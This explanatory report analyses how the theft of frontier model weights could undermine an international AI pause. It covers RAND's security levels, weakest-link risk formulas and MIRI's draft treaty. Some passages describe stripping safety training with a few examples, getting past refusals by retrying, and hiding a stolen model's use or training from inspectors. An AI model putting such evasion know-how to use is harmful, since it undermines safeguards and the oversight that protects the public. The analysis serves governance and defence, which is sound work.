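# Weakest-Link Security in International AI Agreements

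## Model weights, theft and international AI agreements

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could oblige states to pause or limit the training of the most advanced systems. Researchers have drafted agreements of this kind, but no such treaty exists. Limits on training would not solve the problem of theft. A finished AI model is stored in one or more computer files, and whoever steals them has the model. If many companies and states hold such files, a thief needs only one of them to have poor security. The weakest-link argument therefore holds that an agreement protects its members only as well as the least secure holder of a powerful model.

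### What weights are and what a copy costs

A large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots, consists of a mathematical structure and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that fill it in. The weights start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them over an enormous number of calculations until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

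Training an AI model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights from the American research organization, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that using a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). These prices are now old. Training also takes far more hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), training a frontier model (one that at least matches the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips. A single cluster of only a few chips can then run it.

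Stealing a model's weights also removes the need for the training data and the developer's algorithmic improvements, which a rival would need, along with chips, to reproduce the model from scratch. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the weights themselves may reveal. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI by prior approval, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model.

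Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little more than two hours to move over a connection of one gigabit per second. This size gives the defender some help. RAND expects the theft of terabytes to be easier to notice or block than the theft of a few pages of code, and a holder can cap the rate at which data leaves the building. But a thief can compress the weights if they are willing to retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites preliminary work on compressing weights to about one bit per number, which would cut the file to an eighth of its size if the developer stored eight bits per number.

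### Why nobody can undo a theft

Stolen model weights cannot be recovered the way a stolen machine sometimes can, because the developer still has the original and the thief can make more copies at almost no cost. Barnett describes a state that has trained a dangerous model, which other states know about, and then honestly deletes every copy. The state may still have no feasible way to prove the deletion to the others. Confirming that a thief has deleted stolen weights would be harder still, because the thief has no reason to prove it.

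Theft also ends the developer's control over who uses the model and for what, and a thief can remove the safety training added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens the risks to those of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, except that a stolen model may come without any of the mitigations.

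RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best at the time, or two on a looser reading. The press reports behind the count concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, which is compatible with RAND's count if leaks are not treated as thefts. Neither finding is much evidence of what states have done in secret, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

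### What an agreement might contain

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft agreement with commentary. The team defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which it thinks could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, and other states would join over time. A Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections and set the technical standards.

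The core of the draft is a limit on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The coalition would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. For existing models, the draft bars further training above 10^23 FLOP.

Developers already train models with more compute than these limits allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The agreement would therefore stop new frontier training but let people keep using existing models, a benefit its drafters say they want to preserve. The weights of those models would remain in data centres and need guarding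 for as long as the agreement lasted.

The draft relies mainly on controlling chips because software is hard to monitor. Parties would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need two years of nonstop use at their full rated speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, and twenty to reach 10^25, so an undeclared cluster below the limit is of little use for large-scale training. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that makes training more efficient. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft would permit responses ranging from sanctions to, in the extreme, targeted military action. According to MIRI's summary, the Technical Body would coordinate "fit-for-purpose" security standards at the monitored facilities.

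All of this is a proposal, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will to adopt it does not exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the wording but gives the governing role to an international agency with a 15-member council.

### Holders, parties and defectors

A holder is any organization that has a usable copy of frontier weights. Holders can include the developer, a cloud company that hosts the model, a state agency that runs it on its own machines, and an outside evaluator that has received a copy for testing. A treaty body can also become a holder. MIRI's draft would let the Technical Body test new models. To limit exposure, the Technical Body's staff could review sensitive material in person at the developer's site. Someone who only sends questions to a model over a network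 is not a holder, because they don't receive a copy of the weights.

A party is a state that has joined the agreement and is responsible for the holders of model weights within its jurisdiction. One party may be responsible for many holders, some of them private firms that would rather spend their money on things other than security.

A defector is anyone who does what the agreement forbids. There are four kinds:

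- a state that never joined
- a party that cheats in secret
- a party that withdraws
- a non-state group, such as a criminal or terrorist organization

Scher and colleagues name states outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects inside it as threats to their plan. Their draft requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice, during which the coalition may act to ensure that the state does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. Inspectors can count and remove chips, but they cannot reliably do the same with hidden copies of weights, for the reason Barnett gives about deletion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if weights capable of helping to build weapons of mass destruction became public, non-state groups would be a greater concern than a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely to make a bioweapon.

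The defector and the thief may be different actors. A criminal group could steal weights and sell them to a state outside the agreement. A party that cheats may not need a thief, since it can pressure a company in its own territory. RAND warns that firms in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets will have a much harder time protecting their weights than its analysis implies.

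### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for comparing the security of organizations that hold model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, the report lists 38 ways of attacking a holder of weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

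| Level | Attack it should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; skilled hackers firing at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
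| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies; the top states can run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, but for SL5 it claims only that one could plausibly say so. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach without further research and help from national security agencies. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5.

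The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper half of the scale is therefore best read as informed opinion about attacks that few people have seen. The scale also does not specify which level a given model needs, so an agreement would have to decide that. Most frontier developers would be starting low on the scale, between SL2 and SL3, according to Thiergart's informal guess in May 2025.

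### The argument in five steps

With these terms the weakest-link argument runs as follows.

1. A stolen copy of frontier weights gives a defector much of what the agreement withholds.
2. One theft can supply many defectors.
3. Thieves go where comparable weights are easiest to take.
4. The least secure holder therefore limits the protection that everyone gets.
5. An agreement must therefore set a minimum of security for all holders, help the weaker parties to protect their weights, or exclude those that cannot meet the minimum.

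This form of the argument is reconstructed from several works, each of which supplies a part. The claim about the value of a stolen copy has the most published support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes how an adversary with stolen weights could replicate a model's capabilities without doing any of the research, then remove the safeguards and redistribute the result at scale. It therefore also makes the claim that one theft can supply many. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for halting or restricting AI development. It concludes that security measures and limits on open release are essential to most of the plans, because models could become impossible to control if they spread. Several of these works come from MIRI and share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the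 number of titles suggests.

RAND warns that a developer may protect its main systems thoroughly and still lose its model weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The weakest-link argument extends this warning from one company's copies to all the parties to a treaty. Suppose five parties hold comparable models, four guarded at SL4 and one at SL2. A criminal syndicate that would probably fail against the four can try the fifth, and the other four parties' security does nothing to stop it there. It matters that the models are comparable, because thieves may not want a model that is years out of date, even if it is badly guarded. The weakest link is therefore the holder from which a thief can most easily take sufficiently capable weights.

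Several authors propose some form of common security rule. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list security requirements among the measures that countries might coordinate to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with mandatory information security audits, which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the possibility that rival states could develop shared standards for securing weights while keeping their own measures confidential.

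A security floor is a minimum security standard that binds every holder of model weights. Assistance means money, equipment, training or threat information that helps a party protect its weights better. Exclusion has two forms with different effects. An agreement may bar a party from holding frontier weights but keep it as a member, or it may refuse or end the state's membership. A state that loses its membership keeps whatever weights it already has.

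## When the least secure holder sets the protection for all

The weakest-link argument assumes that thieves go where comparable weights are easiest to take. Whether they do, and how much the least secure holder then limits everyone's protection, depends on how many thieves there are, how well they know their targets and what they could steal from that holder. Models of similar problems from economics and computer science help show how much difference one weak holder makes.

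### Sums, minimums and maximums

A public good, such as a flood barrier, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of the good equals the sum of the members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983; diagram corrected in Hirshleifer, 1985) set out two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contribution. In symbols, X = min x_i, where x_i is member i's contribution and X is the amount everyone receives. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

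Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators, and illustrates them with a walled city. The sum matters if the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined effort, the minimum matters if the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, and the maximum matters if the city has several walls and only the highest one counts. A hard-working builder can make up for a lazy one under the sum rule, but under the weakest-link rule, anything a builder adds above the lowest point adds no protection.

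Varian also modeled how reliability changes as a group grows, assuming that all members value the system equally but have different costs of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends on the member with the highest costs. A larger group is likely to include someone with even higher costs, so the system becomes less reliable as members join. Under the sum rule, reliability depends on the member with the lowest costs, so larger groups are more reliable. If all members are identical, adding more does not change reliability under the weakest-link rule.

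Many real problems fall between these rules. Hirshleifer describes intermediate cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each one a weight. Giving every contribution a weight of 1 produces the ordinary sum, while giving the smallest a weight of 1 and the others 0 produces the weakest-link rule. Economists use the term "weaker-link" goods for those that follow a softer version of the weakest-link rule. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find them common in cross-border problems such as building dikes and monitoring the atmosphere.

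### One thief or many

Theft adds an opponent who chooses where to strike. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) distinguishes two games that are easy to confuse. In the weakest-link game, the lowest level of protection in a network applies to every member, so a breach anywhere harms everyone. In the weakest-target game, the attacker breaks into the member with the lowest protection and leaves the others unharmed. A spammer who needs a few hijacked computers and does not care whose they are attacks this way.

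Theft of model weights combines the two games. The thief picks a victim, as in the weakest-target game, but the harm spreads, as in the weakest-link game, because a defector with a stolen copy can threaten even parties with excellent security.

Let p_i be the chance that an attack on holder i succeeds in a given year. If a single thief can make one attempt a year and knows which holder is weakest, the chance of a theft somewhere is simply the highest p_i:

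risk = max p_i

This is the weakest-link rule in terms of risk. The group is only as safe as its least secure holder, so the other holders can't make it safer by improving their own security.

Suppose instead that thieves attack every holder, and that success against one makes success against another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one theft is then:

risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. Each term is the chance that one holder gets through the year without a theft, so their product is the chance that all of them do.

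In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) use the same kind of formula in a simulation of ransomware, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. They start with 5,000 organizations and 50 gangs, and each gang picks 100 victims a year at random. Each gang therefore has a 2% chance of picking a given organization, and the chance that at least one gang picks it is 1 − 0.98^50, or 63.6%. They judged this reasonably close to the share of real organizations hit in recent years.

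The right formula for weights depends on who the thief is. A criminal group with enough money for one serious operation has to choose a target. A leading state may not have to, because the operations RAND attributes to the top states each year probably outnumber the frontier holders. Drafters need to consider both.

### An invented example with five holders

Suppose five holders have equally capable models. Four each face a 2% chance of theft per year, and the fifth faces a 20% chance. These numbers are invented to show how the formulas behave.

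| Change | One thief who picks the weakest holder | Independent attacks on every holder |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 26.2% |
| Halve the risk at the four strong holders, to 1% each | 20% | 23.2% |
| Raise the fifth holder to the others' standard (2%) | 2% | 9.6% |
| Remove the fifth holder's weights | 2% | 7.8% |
| Expel the fifth holder's state, which keeps the weights | 20% | 26.2% |

If attacks are independent, the group is less secure than its weakest member. The starting risk is 26.2%, compared with 20% for the fifth holder alone, because the strong holders can fail too. Halving the risk at all four strong holders lowers the total by three percentage points, while bringing the fifth up to their standard lowers it by more than sixteen. Even perfect security at the other four would leave the risk at 20%.

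Removing the fifth holder's weights does slightly better than securing them, because a well-guarded copy still carries some risk. Expelling the state without removing the weights changes neither column, because a thief can steal them just as easily from a state outside the agreement.

Independent attacks follow a rule closer to a sum than to a weakest link. The five risks add up to 28%, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is slightly lower, at 26.2%, because more than one theft could happen in the same year. But because the sum is of risks rather than efforts, a strong holder can remove only its own share. It can't offset the fifth holder's share the way a hard-working builder could make up for a lazy one.

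Yearly figures also understate the problem, because a theft is permanent and a halt might last for decades. If the yearly chances stay the same and are independent, the chance of at least one theft within ten years is 95% from the starting position. Securing the fifth holder's weights to the 2% standard lowers it to 64%, and removing those weights lowers it to 55%. A standard that looks strict for one year may therefore be too weak for a long agreement, even if every holder meets it.

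### How the number of holders adds to the risk

Fifteen holders at 2% each face a combined risk of 26.1%, almost the same as the original five with their one weak member. A group with no weak link can therefore be just as exposed if it has enough copies. Varian's result that adding identical members is harmless does not apply here, because it assumes that the weakest member alone determines whether the system works.

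*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys a family of games that show the same effect when both sides can choose where to spend. In one, a defender with budget X must protect n points, while an attacker with budget Y needs to break through at only one. Whoever spends more at a point wins it, and the defender wins ties. Each side needs to stay within its budget only on average. The defender's best strategy is to draw a random amount and spend that same amount on each point, while the attacker's is to put everything into one point chosen at random.

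If the defender's budget is at least n times the attacker's, the chance of keeping every point safe is:

1 − nY / 2X

With a smaller budget, the defender's chance of staying safe is X / (2nY), which is below one half. In effect, the defender faces an attacker who is n times as rich. To stay safe nine times out of ten, a defender needs five times the attacker's budget to protect one point and 25 times to protect five.

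In this game, one defender controls the whole budget and no point starts out weaker than another, whereas the parties to a treaty have separate budgets and very different starting positions. But the game separates the effect of having many targets from the effect of having a weak one, and having many targets is a large disadvantage even when none is weaker than the rest.

Having fewer holders could improve security, but concentration has its own risks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether to merge the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and the single project could spend more on each. But it might also provoke more serious attacks earlier, leaving less time to prepare.

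Some exposure grows with the number of employees and buildings, not the number of projects, so one very large project could give thieves more ways in than several small ones. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but a more tempting target, and it does not know which effect would be larger. Forethought describes its note as rough, but the point about temptation shows a gap in the formulas, which hold each p_i fixed when the other holders change.

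### Thieves who move on or choose badly

Criminals do seem to look for weak points and to move when one closes. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) reports that when British banks began to ask for a PIN instead of a signature on card payments, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. The banks had not expected the criminals to adapt so quickly. Criminals who run networks of hijacked computers likewise concentrate on the most careless internet providers, and move only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. This evidence only partly supports the claim about thieves of frontier weights, because these criminals can try many times and learn from failure, and a weight thief may not be able to.

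*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) treats this kind of movement as a harm that one defender's good security does to others. In the five-holder example, thieves who can no longer attack the fifth holder may turn to the other four. If removing the fifth holder's weights doubled the risk at each of the others to 4%, the total risk would be 15.1% instead of 7.8%, still well below the original 26.2%. The risk at each remaining holder would have to rise to about 7.3%, more than three and a half times its original level, for the removal to have no benefit.

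Further improvement also becomes harder once the weakest holder is as secure as the others. When all five holders have a 2% risk, halving the total risk means halving the risk at every one. Varian likewise notes that raising the minimum takes effort from everyone, whereas under the sum rule any one member can raise the total.

Thieves may also fail to identify the weakest holder. The attackers in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation cannot see how well a victim is protected, so they work from an estimate of the average. In the five-holder example, a thief who picked a target at random would have a 5.6% chance of success, compared with 20% for one who knew which holder was weakest. Secrecy can therefore protect a weak holder for a while, but it offers much less protection against a state that attacks all five.

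Böhme and Moore make the opposite assumption, that the attacker knows what every attack would cost and the defender has to guess. In one of their calculations, a moderately uncertain defender faces 25 possible threats. If it can invest only once, it does best to defend against 12 of them. If it can invest again later, it defends against nine at first and waits for attacks to reveal where it should spend next. Attacks then occur in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the defender earns a better return on its security spending.

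This strategy works because each attack in the calculation costs the defender only $25,000 of a $1 million asset, so the defender can afford to learn from its losses. A holder of frontier weights cannot learn this way, so parties to an agreement would have to find their weak links before a thief did.

### Shared suppliers

The independent-attack formula assumes that thefts from different holders are unrelated. But several holders may use the same cloud software or security product, and a single flaw in it could expose them all.

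If each holder's own risk stays the same, a tendency for thefts to happen together lowers the chance of at least one theft. In the five-holder example, that chance is 20% if the strong holders lose their weights only in years when the fifth does too, and 28% if no two thefts ever occur in the same year. Correlation alone can't move it outside that range. Clustering does make several thefts in one year more likely, but this matters less for an agreement that one theft could undo.

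A shared supplier is a more serious problem when it gives thieves an additional way in. Suppose all five holders depend on a supplier with a 5% yearly chance of a breach that exposes everyone's weights, on top of the risks they already face. The total risk rises from 26.2% to 29.9%. Bringing the fifth holder up to the 2% standard then reduces it to 14.1%, compared with 9.6% without the supplier. The supplier is then the weakest point, but it may not hold any weights itself, so a security rule that covered only holders would not apply to it.

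A weak company can also give thieves a route into a stronger one. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole many of the plans for a fighter aircraft that a large number of companies helped build. Although the government had strong reasons to protect the design, the attackers broke into some of the less secure companies and used that access to reach others.

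This is one example from a different industry, but it shows how a weak organization can raise the risk at a strong one. Assuming that attacks are independent excludes this possibility. Better security at the weak organization would also protect its partners. *Multidefender Security Games* includes both this benefit and the harm from displaced attacks, so whether one holder's security helps or hurts the others depends on how closely their systems are connected.

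### Which weights count

So far the five holders have had equally capable models. If the least secure holder has only an outdated model, its poor security matters much less, especially if anyone could download a better open-weight model.

One way to account for this is to set a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a stolen copy would let a defector do what the agreement is supposed to prevent. The calculation then includes only the holders whose weights reach it:

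risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), for holders at or above the threshold

If the fifth holder's model falls below the threshold, the risk in the example is 7.8%, the same as if its weights did not exist. Spending money to protect that model would not reduce the risk to the agreement, although the holder might have other reasons to protect it.

A sharp threshold is a simplification, because the harm from a stolen model probably rises gradually with its capability. A thief might also accept a lower chance of success in return for a better model. In the example, an attack on a strong holder is a tenth as likely to succeed as an attack on the fifth, so a thief with one attempt who wanted the best result on average would choose the strong holder if its model were worth more than ten times as much. The threshold may also fall over time. Better methods or more computing power could let a defector turn an older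 model into a dangerous one, so parties would have to keep reviewing which holders have models above the threshold.

The value of the weights also affects how hard thieves try. In Varian's simple model of one attacker and one defender, the outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to the potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to try as hard as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. An agreement that stops new frontier training could make the best existing weights more valuable to a defector who has no other way to get them. The holders might then need stronger security than before.

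The weakest-link claim therefore needs to be narrower. An agreement protects no better than the least secure holder of weights above the danger threshold if thieves can find that holder. It protects somewhat less well if they can attack many holders, and each additional copy above the threshold adds to the risk.

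## What a stolen copy gives a defector

The weakest-link argument assumes that a stolen copy gives a defector much of what the agreement withholds, and that a single theft can supply many defectors. A working AI programme needs more than weights, so the value of a copy depends on what else the defector has. It also depends on whether the defector could have obtained something similar without stealing.

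### What a thief can do with the files

Open-weight models give the best evidence, because downloading a model puts a person in nearly the same position as stealing one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared leading open and closed models in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model while its weights stay private. None of this works on a copy that someone else runs on private machines.

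Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is quick and cheap to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20, and AISI's finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Sometimes removal is unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

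The removal takes little computing power, by a rough estimate. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. For a model that uses 50 billion weights at a time, training on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 3 × 10^16 FLOP. One H100 at its full rated speed would finish in about half a minute. MIRI's draft begins to require approval at a level more than 300,000 times as high.

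Running a stolen model for a single job is also cheap. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85 at Anthropic's prices. A thief would pay for chips and electricity instead.

AI research needs much more computing power. A defector could set many copies of the model to work on better training methods, which is the use that most threatens an agreement against superintelligence. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter issue from July 2026, reports that OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" later that year and expected to use about eight times as much effective computing power for it as DeepSeek had in total. A thief with a few chips could run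 only a few research assistants, so they would make slow progress.

The thief can also pass the files on. A state that steals a model to get ahead of its rivals has reason to keep it secret, but a criminal group may sell it to several buyers and an activist may publish it, so one theft can supply many defectors. Even a copy kept secret is a risk, because the agreement doesn't require the thief to protect the weights, and a second thief may find that copy easier to steal than the original.

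### What three kinds of defector still lack

A large state outside the agreement probably has engineers and data centres, but its main shortage is likely to be chips. According to Transformer, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told his investors in remarks that leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model, and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

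Those 16,000 chips are 8% of what Liang wanted for training, but if one copy of a finished model needed 16 chips, they could run a thousand copies, each serving many users. Theft is worth most to a state that has enough chips to run a frontier model but too few to train one. DeepSeek is an example of that shortage but not of a defector, because China would be a leading party under MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Theft could save that developer most of that time.

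A secret programme inside a party to the agreement may need little from outside. It can draw on the country's own researchers, and it may already have weights that a domestic company trained before the agreement. Stealing a rival's model helps if that model is better. The programme's main difficulty is hiding its work from inspectors, and with a stolen model it may not need hidden chips. MIRI's draft lets parties keep running existing models in monitored data centres, where the monitoring is mainly meant to catch forbidden training. A party could run a stolen model there and declare it as ordinary use.

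Some of the proposed checks would miss a stolen model that only answers queries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips, which would leave enough capacity to answer text queries but too little for the groups to train a model together. MIRI's draft also allows inspectors to rerun declared work, which could expose the deception if they checked which model had done the work.

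Small groups differ so much that a single picture of them is misleading. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe possible attackers by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organizational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- the time they can spend

A stolen model can make up for some missing skill and knowledge, but it can't provide a laboratory, and it is little help to a group that has no money or can't keep its members together.

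How much a stolen copy helps depends on the kind of attack. A group that wants to make a biological weapon still has to do physical work, whereas one that wants to break into computers can do nearly everything with software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI trends, includes an October 2026 test of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A small group could afford that but would struggle to steal weights from a well-guarded holder, so it would more likely buy or download a copy.

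### What a thief could train in secret

MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those weights, but they think an agreement can still limit how much people change the models.

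On assumptions that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside monitored facilities, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and, at the same speed, the 10^23 cap in 73 days. A thief with such a cluster could do all the further training that the draft permits anyone to do, without asking for approval, and could then train past the cap with no change visible from outside.

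The following times extend the same assumptions to larger clusters. The last column gives MIRI's view of how hard they would be to find.

| Hidden cluster | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years | Challenging to enforce |
| 100 H100s | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | Quite difficult to find below this size |
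| 1,000 H100s | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Probably easy to find |

A defector without stolen weights has to train a model from scratch. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Repeating that in secret would take 10,000 H100s about 77 days, and intelligence services could probably find a cluster of that size. A defector who steals the weights starts with the finished model and has only the further training left to do, which fits on machines that are much easier to hide.

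By the rule of thumb above, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model that uses 50 billion weights at a time on about 330 billion tokens. That is plenty for teaching a model a specialized subject, and the thief would not have to follow the draft's list of approved training methods. It is uncertain whether the thief could produce a large gain in general ability, because that depends on data and skill as well as computing power. Training also needs more memory than running the same model, so a very large model might not fit on 16 chips without shortcuts.

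Memory also limits the running of large models, though not by much. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3, which it announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the total memory of sixteen H100s, which is about 1.3 terabytes. But the draft's limit is based only on speed, and Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 and has three-quarters more memory. Sixteen H200s would easily hold the model.

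A defector could also spread the work over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better distributed training methods could let many modest clusters carry out one large run. MIRI's draft forbids owners from networking small clusters for this purpose, but inspectors would have to discover the network to enforce the ban.

All these limits apply to training, but a stolen model may be dangerous without further training. Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments must control its use as well as further training. They say the same of a system that could do much of the work of AI development, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for the limits on hardware. Their draft focuses on training, and they expect controls on use to be more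 invasive, so they want the halt to come before anyone trains such a system.

If the halt came after a model already had the dangerous ability, a defector who stole a copy would gain that ability at once, and the cap on further training would not prevent it. To control how the model was used, inspectors would have to know about every copy and watch what people did with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one promising way to do this, which is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor the data centre closely, but that depends on the same security the thief would already have defeated.

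### How a pause keeps a stolen model valuable

In a race, a stolen model soon falls behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. On that estimate, about four months after a thief stole the best closed model, anyone could download an equally capable one for free. By then the original developer would have a better model, and the thief would have to break in again to get it.

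A pause stops this loss of value, because the stolen model stays level with the best lawful ones for as long as nobody may train a successor. Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a race, open models take four months to reach the level closed models have now. If open and closed developers all stopped on the same day, the 8-point gap would remain, and theft would be one of the few ways to close it.

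Better training methods could still wear the advantage away. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On Epoch's figure, GPT-5 took 66 times as much as the draft allows for a new model. If methods kept improving at the old rate, the number of years before a permitted run could match GPT-5 would be:

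t = ln 66 / ln 3 ≈ 3.8

The lawful route to GPT-5's level would take nearly four years even if the draft's restrictions on research failed completely, and longer if they worked. Progress is uneven, though, and a sudden discovery could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2 in a single step.

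A pause also makes it easier for a defector to gain ground with a stolen model than it would be in a race, where many other developers would be improving theirs too. Because the others stop during a pause, even slow, secret improvement could eventually put the defector ahead of everyone who kept the rules.

### When ability spreads without theft

Protecting weights achieves little if defectors can get the same ability in other ways. Some developers publish their weights. Rivals use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of a better one. Methods also leak, or other researchers discover them independently.

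Recent evidence shows that these routes work quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Open models from 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

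In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the open model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's own measure of hacking ability, a slightly larger gap than AISI's earlier range. The two organizations used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened. Together, the estimates suggest that stealing a model in the middle of a race gives the thief a lead of several months over people who wait for a free one.

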